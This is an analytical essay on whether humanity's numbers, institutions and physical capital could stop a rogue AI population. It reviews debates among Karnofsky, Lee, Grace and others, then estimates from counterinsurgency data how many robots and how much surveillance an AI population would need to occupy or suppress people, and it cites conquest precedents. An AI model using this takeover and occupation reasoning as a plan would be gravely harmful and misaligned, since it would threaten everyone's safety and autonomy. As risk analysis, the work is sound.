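# Human numbers, institutions and physical capital as counterweights to AI populations

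## The argument that humanity starts with the advantage

A human counterweight to artificial intelligence is an advantage that people hold over AI systems and could use to stop or deter them from taking control of the world. The usual candidates are numbers (about eight billion people), institutions such as states, courts and armies, and physical capital, meaning land, factories, power plants and weapons. They matter to the study of catastrophic risk because AI is software that its owners can copy, which makes possible an AI population, meaning many copies of AI systems running at once and able to act as workers or agents. A rogue AI is a system, or a group of them, that acts against the wishes of everyone with legitimate authority over it. People who doubt that a rogue AI population could win usually point to the incumbency advantage, which is that humans already hold the territory, institutions,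 industry and weapons, and AI systems would have to take them.

The argument that humanity starts with the advantage responds to a case Holden Karnofsky made in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence, a system far beyond any human mind, that wins through its inventions. Karnofsky supposed only an AI that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its makers could use the same computers to run a great many copies, several hundred million by his estimate. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until their population and economy rivaled the human ones. If they then coordinated against humanity, Karnofsky argued, they could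 defeat it, by which he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left aside why they would want to. On his account, the outcome depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans.

### The reply and the people who make it

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks such a population would start with almost none of the resources that matter. In a post on his site Understanding AI, he wrote that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would begin without control of any of them. He developed the point in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Lee, 2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy to chess, where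 machines have outplayed the best humans for decades. Lee objects that chess players start with equal pieces, see the whole board and follow simple rules, so a small edge in skill can decide the game. In the real world, he argues, governments and large corporations begin with the essential resources, while a rogue AI begins with a "massive material disadvantage".

His historical evidence comes from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the first atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them came out of the war with significant political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept control because the scientists' ideas were useless until a government enriched the uranium and intercepted the messages. This is decent evidence that insight needs a state's facilities and staff to have an effect, but weaker evidence about whether AIs could take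 over. Fermi and Turing were not trying to rule anybody, and there were few people like them, whereas Karnofsky has in mind hundreds of millions of AI copies acting together.

Lee's second argument from chess is that a player who is losing to a machine can run a copy of the same machine and play its moves. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly ahead of the smartest people, and rival laboratories to catch up within months, so the important contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Karnofsky had already rejected a version of this argument, on the grounds that a balance of power among AI systems protects nobody if the systems share goals that differ from human ones and are willing to coordinate. But in that post he assumes they will coordinate and does not argue for it. Lee grants that it is hard to be sure while no superintelligent systems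 exist.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises a different doubt, about how much intelligence can achieve. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American's power comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from banks, networks and other systems that coordinate strangers. So nobody should expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to out-invent a society. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though it recruited the famously gifted mathematician John von Neumann.

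An individual's share of that common power also depends on what other people allow them, such as a job, wages, property, a vote or a hearing. AI systems may get none of these. If their owners collect the proceeds of their work, the systems need not get richer. Grace adds that people have reason to avoid hiring an AI whose values they cannot check, even when it does the job well.

Grace also finds little sign that intelligence beats other advantages over time. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, and the most intelligent people do not run the world. People with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. One could object that humans are too similar in ability for comparisons among them to prove much. Grace answers that human ability varies a good deal, using chess ratings as evidence. The gap between the best and worst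 human players is about 2,000 points, and the gap between amateur and random play is loosely estimated at 400 to 2,800.

Grace also separates two assumptions that are usually made together. One is that whoever has more control today will have a still larger share tomorrow, and the other is that whoever is more intelligent will gain share even when starting from behind. She calls both questionable. But doubt about the first also weakens the case for an incumbency advantage, because a head start can shrink if control does not compound.

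Grace's case is strongest against a lone genius, but Karnofsky describes an entity on the scale of a society, and Grace allows that such an entity could accomplish what a society can. She treats the total amount of AI labor as an open empirical question. She thinks all AI together probably could not take over the world if it were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if it matched a million present-day civilizations. Of her arguments, only the one about property, rights and trust still applies to a large AI population. She ends by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" but sees no way to conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

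Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a more philosophical version of the argument, also in response to Yudkowsky and Soares, who define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. The critic objects that this definition assumes their conclusion by treating understanding and acting as one ability. A system might understand a power station perfectly and have no way to affect it.

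*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) provides some evidence of how widely these replies circulate. The researchers used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show that has hosted many AI researchers. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They then grouped the chains by causal story and counted the speakers for each. In five of the optimistic stories, something would hold a capable AI back.

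| What holds AI back | The causal story | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and safeguards | People can supervise, unplug or shut down AI, as societies already restrain other powerful agents with laws | 4 |
| Rivalry among AI systems | AIs with different goals check one another, and defensive AI is at least as smart as attacking AI | 2 |
| Physical and infrastructural limits | Advanced AI needs specialized computing plant that takes years to build, so society has time to respond | 2 |
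| Dependence on humans | AI cannot survive or reproduce without human infrastructure and would die out if civilization collapsed | 1 |
| The planet's resources | A runaway AI would need more energy and material than Earth has | 1 |

Other kinds of optimism were more common. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, eight held that the danger lies in human misuse because AI has no will of its own, and five thought AI would lack the drives that make evolved creatures seek dominance. All three groups deny that a capable and hostile AI will appear, at least soon, so their views don't help if one does. Doubt about superintelligence also doesn't answer Karnofsky's argument, which requires only human-level ability. These counts cover the guests of one podcast, and a reply's popularity among them doesn't show whether it is sound.

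Koçak and colleagues also looked at where opposing chains diverge. Causal claims made up 40 percent of the root disagreements on existential risk, against 29 percent if disagreements had simply tracked how often speakers made such claims. Forecasts made up 26 percent, against an expected 11, and disputes about present facts only 19 percent, against an expected 39. The incumbency reply fits this pattern. Hardly anyone disputes who owns the power plants today, but people disagree about what owning them would accomplish in a conflict and about who, or what, will be running them by then.

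### What losing would mean

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to cover several outcomes: humanity could go extinct, people could live under AI systems that compel them by force, or they could live, perhaps comfortably, with no say in where civilization goes. A counterweight can prevent one of these outcomes without preventing another.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power *over* someone, the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not, from power *to*, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Power over others can be harmless, such as a good basketball coach's power over a consenting team. Bales calls illegitimate power over others domination, and this is the forcible control that many people picture when they hear of an AI takeover. He uses incapacitation to mean that people lose the power to build a decent life,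 with food, shelter and friends, and disenfranchisement to mean that humanity as a species loses its influence over the shape of civilization. He sets extinction aside as a separate subject, though he notes that it would plausibly bring disenfranchisement.

This distinction exposes a gap in the quick argument that AI growth leads to human defeat. AI systems with almost any goal have some reason to seek power to do things, in the form of money, energy and equipment. Humans don't necessarily lose by this, just as nobody loses power when a researcher cures cancer and gets rich. Domination, however, always requires someone to be dominated. An AI population could therefore become vast and wealthy without defeating humans. Bales suggests that growth might still lead to defeat if AI systems acquired scarce resources at human expense, or used their wealth to control people, either for their labor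 or to keep them from interfering.

Bales imagines that humans keep nuclear weapons with which they could strike back even after an attack. AI systems might then decide that Earth is not worth the risk, leave it to humanity, and build their own civilization in the rest of the galaxy. This counterweight would leave people alive and free to run their own affairs, but they would have no say in most of what happened afterwards.

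If AI systems need human labor, they have a reason to keep people alive but also a reason to control them. Bales calls the range of abilities in which this holds the "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to dominate humans but still weak enough to want their work or fear their resistance. A much stronger AI would gain little from ruling people, but it would also have one less reason not to harm them. Bales leaves open whether any AI will ever be in this zone. Even there, trade might serve an AI better than force, because people would retaliate against force with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

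Retaliation of that sort deters but does not physically prevent anything, and the difference matters more with machines than with human enemies. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a study of American defense planning, warns that a rogue AI would have different motivations and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Cutting a cable works whatever the AI wants, but a threat works only if the AI has something it would rather not lose.

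Institutions depend on a similar bargain. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) contains a theorem that institutions are enough to protect people only while the AI's dependence on humans, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that humans need. Dependence falls as machines take over human work, but the share humans need may also fall if AI makes the economy far larger, so it is not obvious in advance which way the balance will shift.

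### Embedding and three questions

All of these advantages change as people hand work to AI. Embedding is the degree to which an economy or a state relies on AI to keep working. Joseph Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, would find automated factories, laboratories, weapons and electrical grids much easier to control than ones that need human input and labor. A plant that needs a human crew stops if the crew refuses to work.

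Human control of physical work can be weaker than it looks. Under Lee's post on Understanding AI, one commenter described an Amazon warehouse where people take goods off shelves and pack them as a computer directs. A rogue AI that took over the computer could ship whatever it liked without the staff noticing. The commenter also imagined captured navigation software sending drivers into traffic jams. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams and consumer drones to taking over the world. That objection is fair, but the warehouse example still shows that people can staff a workplace without controlling it.

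The two sides are closer on embedding than they first appear. In the same discussion on Understanding AI, Lee agreed that if people put AI in charge of everything, they would be in trouble should it turn against them. He would keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, but he allowed that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so. Karnofsky expects them to lack both. He thinks profits will by default lead people to spread AI throughout the economy, potentially with control of large numbers of robots and weapons. So even Lee's version of the incumbency reply depends partly on predicting that people will show restraint. One commenter argued that such restraint would be more expensive in the long run than making AI systems share human aims. Karnofsky does not think low embedding is clearly safe either, because a single rogue AI in a world with few others could copy itself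 with little competition for server space.

AI systems that were deeply embedded in society could also gain control without a fight. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that people might hand over so much that they could no longer take automated operations back. Such a slow loss of human influence, without a sudden attack, is called gradual disempowerment.

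A list of what humans own therefore does little to show that humanity starts with the advantage. The value of each counterweight depends on which people must act, whether they can act without AI, and whether they can act in time.

Nearly all of the world's eight billion people would have no part in stopping a rogue AI. The work might fall to the operators of a power grid, the officers of one army, or a judge who signs an order. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs exploit this by bribing, deceiving or threatening a few well-placed people, who rent servers and buy land in their own names so that the authorities see only ordinary human property. A few people matter just as much in Lee's scenario, but they are the local officials and new recruits who would spot a secret weapons factory and report it.

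Embedding AI has weakened those people only to the extent that they can't act without it. An officer who relies on AI to find the target, check the report and pass on the order has a weapon only as long as those systems cooperate. Lee's trusted second-best AI would be a great help to that officer. But Karnofsky supposes that the AIs people turn to for help may be coordinating with the rest, and in that worst case Lee's AI would be working against the officer. An engineer who can open a breaker by hand can do so whether or not any AI cooperates.

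Lee expects a long warning. Building a top-tier military takes resources, infrastructure and years, and he thinks somebody would notice and stop it long before it became a global threat. Grace describes a future in which AI labor starts as a tiny fraction of the world's total and takes several decades to become most of it, by which time humanity has had plenty of practice with AI power grabs. Karnofsky instead draws on civil wars and revolutions, in which rebels mostly avoid doomed attacks, behave themselves until they see a chance of winning, and then move quickly. He also doubts that people would respond promptly to a visible threat. If AIs had their own base, people could watch them gather money and weapons there and still hesitate to attack, as they hesitate today to attack many relatively small countries.

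## How large a force it takes to hold a hostile population

People who had no part in stopping a rogue AI could still matter afterwards, because an AI population that wanted to rule them would have to keep them from resisting. Occupying armies have often faced a smaller version of this problem, and military researchers have tried to estimate how many troops they need. The usual measure is force density, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants in the area they must control. It includes both foreign and local soldiers, paramilitaries and police.

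### Where the rule of 20 per 1,000 comes from

Planners used to compare the number of troops with the number of insurgents instead. According to Small Wars Journal, this practice seems to have become common during the British campaign against guerrillas in Malaya, although Robert Thompson, a British staff officer there, later said that a journalist had invented the rule.

Quinlivan (1995) argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* that the force needed to restore order should be estimated from the number of inhabitants. Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, reasoned that a government has to protect the population from insurgents and cut off any support the insurgents get from it. That takes guards and patrols wherever people live, even where no insurgent has appeared. The force in towns and villages therefore ends up larger than the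 force hunting insurgents, and it grows with the population.

His cases cover a wide range. The United States has about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab in the early 1990s, in a campaign that critics denounced for disappearances and summary executions. The United States put 6.6 per 1,000 into the Dominican Republic in 1965. Britain used roughly 20 per 1,000 in both Malaya in 1952 (about 111,000 full-time troops and police for 5.5 million people) and Northern Ireland (about 32,000 for 1.6 million).

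Forces of the same density can achieve very different results. After Germany surrendered, the US Constabulary policed most of the American zone with 2.2 per 1,000, and Quinlivan judged this entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market. The United Nations mission in Cambodia also had about 2.2 per 1,000, but it had no presence outside the large population centers and no plausible way to coerce the armed factions, which had signed a ceasefire but had not been defeated.

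Other people drew the minimum of 20 per 1,000 from Quinlivan's article; he never named it as one. He called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and wrote that numbers are necessary for success but do not guarantee it. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), a post from the Dupuy Institute, which studies military history quantitatively, credits him with concluding from 13 cases that success took 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. In 2006 the figure reached the US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual, which states that 20 per 1,000 "is often considered the minimum troop density required". For *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (2010), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues asked the manual's writers what they had meant. The writers said they had needed some benchmark, but the research behind it was too uncertain for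 them to endorse it more firmly.

Army historians were skeptical too. McGrath (2006), in *Boots on the Ground*, averaged the densities of seven operations from the past century or so and, by Kneece and colleagues' account, arrived at a recommendation in the low teens. Timothy Reese, who directed the institute that published the book, wrote in its foreword that the figure of 20 rested on "questionable assumptions". He also warned readers against relying on McGrath's averages, since an average can hide wide variation.

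### What happened when researchers tested it

The war in Iraq made the question urgent, and the US government paid for larger collections of cases. Kneece and colleagues produced the result most favorable to force density. They took 41 large counterinsurgency campaigns since the Second World War, estimated how many people lived in the area where each was actually fought, and fitted a logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some quantity. They put the chance of success at 50 percent with 16 troops per 1,000 and at 75 percent with 40. A logistic curve through those two points has the equation

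ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ 0.046 × (d − 16)

where p is the probability of success and d is the density. On this curve a 90 percent chance takes about 64 per 1,000. An army with no soldiers at all has a 32 percent chance, which is a good reason not to trust the curve far from the middle of the data.

The evidence for densities in the middle of the range also calls for caution. Kneece and colleagues counted a campaign as a success if the government's side was not defeated militarily, which includes stalemates and wars in which the insurgents later got their way politically. When they counted only outright wins, density was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.251, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in four). The main result also loses significance either if density is calculated from the population of the whole country instead of the combat area,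 or if several wars scored as indecisive are scored as losses, as other researchers had scored them. The scoring is a weak point because researchers agreed on the outcome in only about a third of the cases their datasets shared. The report's raw tallies also conflict, with one count giving four losses at densities above 20 and a breakdown by range giving seven.

Other researchers got quite different answers, which the military historian Shawn Woodford compares in The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*. Steven Goode of the US Army's Center for Army Analysis used 42 cases to estimate how large a force it takes to stop and reverse a given level of insurgent violence. His minimum was 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, a seventh of the usual rule. But he also found that more violence requires more soldiers, so 2.8 is the minimum for the mildest conflicts and is little help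 in estimating the force needed against a general uprising.

Andrew Hossack, at a British defense laboratory, compared the number of troops with the number of insurgents in 34 conflicts. The government's side had a 47 percent chance of success with ten troops per insurgent and a 77 percent chance with a hundred. Researchers at The Dupuy Institute used the same kind of ratio on 83 cases and found a much stronger effect, with governments nearly always winning when they had more than ten troops per insurgent. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time at five to one or less and won three-quarters of the time at ten to one or better. They found no correlation between outcomes and force density. The disagreement among these findings probably comes partly from the counts of insurgents, which Kneece and colleagues considered too unreliable for any statistical analysis.

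Jeffrey Friedman published the largest test in 2011. He took 171 campaigns from a list of insurgencies since the First World War and used some 400 additional sources to estimate troop numbers and the populations of the contested areas. Denser forces did better, but he found no support for a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. In his model, going from 5 troops per 1,000 to 80 raises the probability of success by less than 15 percent.

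Friedman's result deserves more weight than the Institute for Defense Analyses regression because he had four times as many cases and also measured density in the contested areas. But in his study, as in all the others, nobody assigned the troops at random. Governments send large forces to wars that are going badly, and if they do this often enough, large forces will appear to achieve little even when each soldier helps. The true effect of numbers may therefore be larger than Friedman's estimate, but there is still no good evidence for a threshold that separates failed occupations from successful ones.

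### The calculation for eight billion people

Multiplying these densities by the population of the world gives a rough idea of the size of the job.

| Security personnel per 1,000 people | Where the density comes from | Force for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The American zone of postwar Germany | 18 million |
| 2.8 | The Center for Army Analysis minimum | 22 million |
| 5.7 | Punjab in the early 1990s | 46 million |
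| 16 | A 50 percent chance of avoiding defeat, from Kneece and colleagues | 128 million |
| 20 | The usual rule of thumb | 160 million |
| 40 | A 75 percent chance of avoiding defeat, from Kneece and colleagues | 320 million |

The table makes it fairly clear that an AI population would need tens or hundreds of millions of bodies to police everyone on Earth the way human armies have policed restive provinces. The several hundred million AI copies that Karnofsky estimates would not meet that need, because a copy on a server cannot stand at a checkpoint or search a house. The size of the force would instead depend on how fast factories could build robots, or how many people would agree to serve.

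The table supports few further conclusions. Punjab, the most populous of the contested territories Quinlivan describes, had about 20 million people, and the world has roughly 400 times as many. Quinlivan concluded that many countries are too big for outsiders to stabilize. The percentages also apply to individual campaigns, so an AI population that tried to hold every region of the world at 40 per 1,000 should expect to lose about a quarter of them, if the regions behaved like the historical cases.

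A worldwide occupation would be easier than the historical cases in some ways. Insurgents have often depended on weapons, money and refuge from a friendly country across the border, and a worldwide occupation would leave no such country. The table also assumes resistance everywhere at once. Kneece and colleagues thought that US forces could manage operations in several large countries only if they could confine those operations to part of the territory. An AI population would likewise need a smaller force if resistance were limited to some areas. If only a tenth of humanity lived where people were actively resisting, a force of 20 per 1,000 people there would number 16 million.

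Other features would make a human population harder for AIs to hold. Historical governments had supporters. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time personnel were police and special constables rather than regular soldiers, and an AI population might or might not find people willing to do that work. Kneece and colleagues also found that forces drawn largely from developed countries did worse than largely local ones, and an AI population would be more foreign than any of those forces. People who believed they were facing an enemy of the whole species might be harder to divide than Malayans or Punjabis were, although people who were fed, housed and left mostly alone might not resist much.

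### Whether machines change the requirement

Part of the historical requirement comes from the needs of soldiers. Quinlivan shows how quickly tours of duty wear out an army. If a fraction f of the troops is deployed at any time and each tour lasts t months, a soldier gets t × (1 − f) / f months between tours. With a fifth of the force deployed on six-month tours, that is 24 months. With a third deployed, soldiers have 12 months to rest, retrain for ordinary war and prepare to go back. He estimated that holding a city of one million with just over 10 soldiers per 1,000 residents could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. If humans had to garrison the world with one soldier in five deployed, keeping 160 million in the field would require an army of 800 million.

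Robots don't need home leave, and they can work longer days. If a soldier is on duty for half of each day, a robot that stops only to recharge could do the work of nearly two. Maintenance would offset some of that gain, since robots need spare parts and people or machines to fit them. Human forces also need support staff. American police departments have 2.3 officers per 1,000 people, or 3.1 employees including civilian staff.

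Surveillance could save more. Much of what a garrison does is watch, and cameras, drones and intercepted messages can do a lot of watching without anyone standing on the corner. AI would remove the old bottleneck of finding enough people to look at the footage and listen to the calls. The machines required would then be roughly

M = N × (d / 1,000) × h / s

where N is the number of inhabitants, d is the historical density, h is the share of the work that needs a body on the spot, and s is the number of soldiers one robot replaces by working longer. At 20 per 1,000, with h at one half and s at two, the world takes 40 million robots and not 160 million. With h at one tenth it takes 8 million. These values of h are guesses. The formula mostly shows that the answer depends on how much of an occupation is watching and how much is going through the door.

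The historical record gives a reason to doubt that machinery helps at all. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), asked why states usually beat insurgents in the nineteenth century and did so much less often in the twentieth, when their armies were far better equipped. They assembled 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. Their explanation is about information. An army that marches on foot and gets its food locally has to deal with the inhabitants every day, and it learns who is who. An army that rides in vehicles and gets its supplies from distant depots learns much less. It then has trouble telling insurgents from everyone else, so its rewards and punishments land on the wrong people, and it may create more insurgents than it removes. (Friedman's list of insurgencies came from this dataset.)

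Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, the heavily mechanized 4th Infantry Division and the 101st Airborne, which had fewer vehicles and worked more on foot. The 101st got on better with the inhabitants and faced less violence. The divisions belonged to the same army and fought in the same war at the same time, but they had different commanders and worked in different parts of the country, so the comparison illustrates the explanation more than it proves it. The statistical finding has a similar problem, because mechanized armies mostly belong to rich states, which tend to fight insurgents abroad. Mechanization still mattered after Lyall and Wilson accounted for whether the army was an occupier, but other differences between rich and poor states could explain part of the finding.

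An army of robots would be the most mechanized in history, and it would neither get food from villages nor have soldiers who chat with people in the market. Lyall and Wilson argue that vehicles hurt an occupier because they keep soldiers from learning about the population. An AI occupier could learn through surveillance instead. It could read messages, follow payments, recognize faces and track who meets whom. It could also talk to everyone at once in their own language, which no foreign army has ever managed. If people relied on their phones for most of daily life, it would probably know more about them than the soldiers of any nineteenth-century army knew about the people they occupied.

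It is less certain that an AI population would know enough, because active resisters are rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 resists actively, which is eight million people worldwide. A system that identifies 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else would flag about 7.9 million resisters and 80 million people who had done nothing. An AI population that punished everyone flagged would be making the mistake that Lyall and Wilson describe, on a much larger scale. If the system wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, about nine in ten of the people it flagged would be resisters. Better AI might achieve that. But resisters would respond by leaving their phones at home, meeting in person and breaking cameras, and the AI would then depend on neighbors who were willing to talk, as armies always have.

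Surveillance also cannot hold a population by itself, because a ruler who knows exactly which house a saboteur sleeps in still needs a force that can get there. With good information, a small mobile force can replace a large static one, which is the best argument that h could be low. But the small force is enough only while its communications network stays up, and the inhabitants of a hostile country can reach and attack a great many parts of a network spread across it.

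AI systems might have advantages that force density doesn't measure. The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* reports on a study of past insurgencies in which every winning government had the same three things, including an adaptable force and a clear show of commitment, and no losing government had all three. AI systems could plausibly do well on those two. They have no voters who tire of a long war and no enlisted soldiers who quit after a third deployment, which was one of Quinlivan's main worries. An AI occupier could wait much longer than a democracy can, so avoiding military defeat might be good enough. That makes the generous definition of success used by Kneece and colleagues less of a flaw here than for a human government.

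### Ruling people, scattering them or fencing them out

All of these figures assume that the AI population wants to govern people where they live, which is the goal that would require the largest force. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that strategies centered on the population take a higher density of forces than strategies centered on the enemy, because protecting or coercing ordinary people uses so much manpower. For forces fighting abroad, coercion also took more troops than winning people over. An AI population that ruled by fear would therefore need a force toward the bottom of the table, 160 million or more before any reduction from surveillance. One that governed well enough for most people to tolerate it might need only the 18 million that the German example implies, though Germany had been thoroughly defeated beforehand.

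A less demanding aim would be to keep people disorganized. The AI population would break up groups that were becoming dangerous, but it wouldn't collect taxes, settle disputes or protect anybody. The force it needed would then depend on the number of active fighters. Governments won three-quarters of the time against popular insurgencies when they outnumbered the fighters ten to one. At that ratio, if one person in every 10,000 were fighting, the AI population would need 8 million machines against 800,000 fighters. If one in 100 were fighting, it would need 800 million machines against 80 million fighters, far more than the usual rule of thumb gives. The two methods agree when two people in every 1,000 are fighting. Keeping people disorganized therefore takes a small force only if it works early, before many of them have joined the fighting, and at that stage surveillance would matter more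 than the number of machines.

An AI population might also leave people alone and guard only what it needs, such as data centers, power stations, chip factories and mines. Force density would then be the wrong measure, because a fenced site has no inhabitants to police. Guarding 10,000 such sites with 500 guards each would take 5 million guards, whether the world had eight billion people or sixteen. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the power lines, roads and cables between the sites, which are long and hard to guard.

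Holding a continuous territory would avoid some of that exposure but would put some people back inside the perimeter. If 5 percent of humanity, or 400 million people, lived there, a force of 20 per 1,000 residents would number 8 million. Quinlivan's warning about enclaves also applies. The ports and capitals that occupiers once hoped to secure with a small landing force before working outward have become enormous. In the early 1990s Havana held 20 percent of Cuba's population and Bogotá 15 percent of Colombia's. An AI population that needed ports would find millions of people living around them. It could pick emptier places, but it would then have to build more for itself.

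Guarding sites also leaves the rest of humanity free to organize, with its governments and armies intact. The AI population would then face states rather than insurgents, and the outcome would depend on missiles, aircraft and the willingness to use them. Human numbers would still help by supporting industry and armies, but the difficulty of policing eight billion people would not protect them.

The difficulty of holding a hostile population would not protect people from an AI population that did not want them alive. Such an AI population would not need a garrison, so estimates of the number of troops needed per inhabitant would not apply. A need for human labor might hold it back, or the damage people could do before they lost.

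## Whether rulers still need people's cooperation

Most governments get by with a much lower force density than 20 per 1,000, because most people obey them most of the time. Governments also need soldiers to clear crowds, officials to work out who owes what tax, and workers to keep the trains and power stations running, and any of these people can refuse. A ruler can punish a few refusers, but only with the help of people who still obey. If refusal spreads far enough, nobody is left to punish them. This is how large numbers of people have gained power over governments with far better weapons. It would give them power over an AI population too, if the AIs needed people for the same jobs.

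### How often refusal works

The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns relied mainly on strikes, boycotts, protests and other kinds of noncooperation. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, the nonviolent ones were over six times more likely to succeed fully.

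Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones partly because more people will join a strike than a guerrilla band, and partly because officials and soldiers change sides more readily when their opponents aren't trying to kill them. When security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, a campaign's chances of success more than quadrupled. But the evidence for the second explanation is mixed. Nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether security forces defected, and nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suspect that civil servants and other civilians sometimes made the difference instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. If so, a ruler who still needed people to run offices and factories would not be safe even with an army that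 never refused an order.

The success rates may overstate how well nonviolence works, because movements that the police crush early are seldom recorded. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. They asked experts to look for missing failures, which helps but can't fully solve the problem. The rates may also be skewed because people choose nonviolence where it is more likely to succeed. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that nonviolence keeps its advantage after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military capacity.

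Chenoweth's research also produced the 3.5 percent rule, the claim that no government has withstood a challenge from 3.5 percent of its population mobilized at a peak event. An organizer quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) called it "kind of a golden rule" among activists. Worldwide, 3.5 percent would be 280 million people. Chenoweth is more cautious than many who use the figure, and in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* describes it as a statistic about past movements and a tendency rather than a law. The uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed even though participation peaked at more than 6 percent of the population, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Organization, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as turnout, and they often come before the big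 crowds, so a very large turnout may partly be a sign that a movement was already doing well.

Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. About 65 percent succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent did in the 2010s. Armed revolts did worse still, at 8 percent. One explanation is that governments have learned to counter movements, for example by infiltrating them and provoking them into violence before they have broad support. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s and only 1.3 percent after 2010, and recent movements have relied heavily on demonstrations while neglecting general strikes. A strike withdraws something the ruler needs, which a march doesn't do by itself. If Chenoweth is right, the decline isn't evidence that refusing to cooperate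 has stopped working. But if the cause is that governments have become better at dividing their opponents, an AI population could learn to do the same by studying the same record.

The campaigns in these studies all faced human opponents, who relied on other humans to carry out their orders. In Serbia in 2000, the security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that a movement may have less leverage over opponents who differ from it in culture, religion or language, and an AI population would differ more than any human opponent has. But its human employees would not differ in this way, and they could refuse its orders for as long as it had to employ them.

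### How a few people have ruled many

Rulers who need a great deal of cooperation can still get it from people who would prefer another ruler. Around 1900, British India had about 300 million inhabitants. The Indian Civil Service, which ran the administration, had roughly 1,000 members, or one for every 300,000 people, and nearly all of them were British. The army had around 70,000 British soldiers and about twice as many Indian ones, which together made 0.7 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. The police and the clerks were almost all Indian, and Indian princes governed about a fifth of the population under British supervision. To hold India with 20 of its own soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, Britain would have needed six million soldiers, about one in seven people then living in the United Kingdom.

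These Indian soldiers, policemen and clerks were collaborators, meaning members of a ruled population who work for the rulers. The arrangement was cheap, but it could fail. In 1857 much of the Bengal Army mutinied, and Britain came closer to losing northern India than at any other time in the century. It won partly because other Indian troops, many from Punjab, fought on its side. Afterwards the British still needed collaborators, but they made it harder for a mutiny to succeed by keeping about one British soldier for every two Indian soldiers and putting nearly all the artillery in British hands.

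The Spanish conquests in the Americas began with even smaller forces. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that an AI could take over the world while starting with a tiny share of its resources. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million. He took the emperor hostage, had to fight his way out of the capital, and then raised a general revolt among peoples who resented Aztec rule. He had taken the capital two years after landing. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a meeting, and governed first through him and later through a puppet successor. Kokotajlo's third case is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European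 soldiers.

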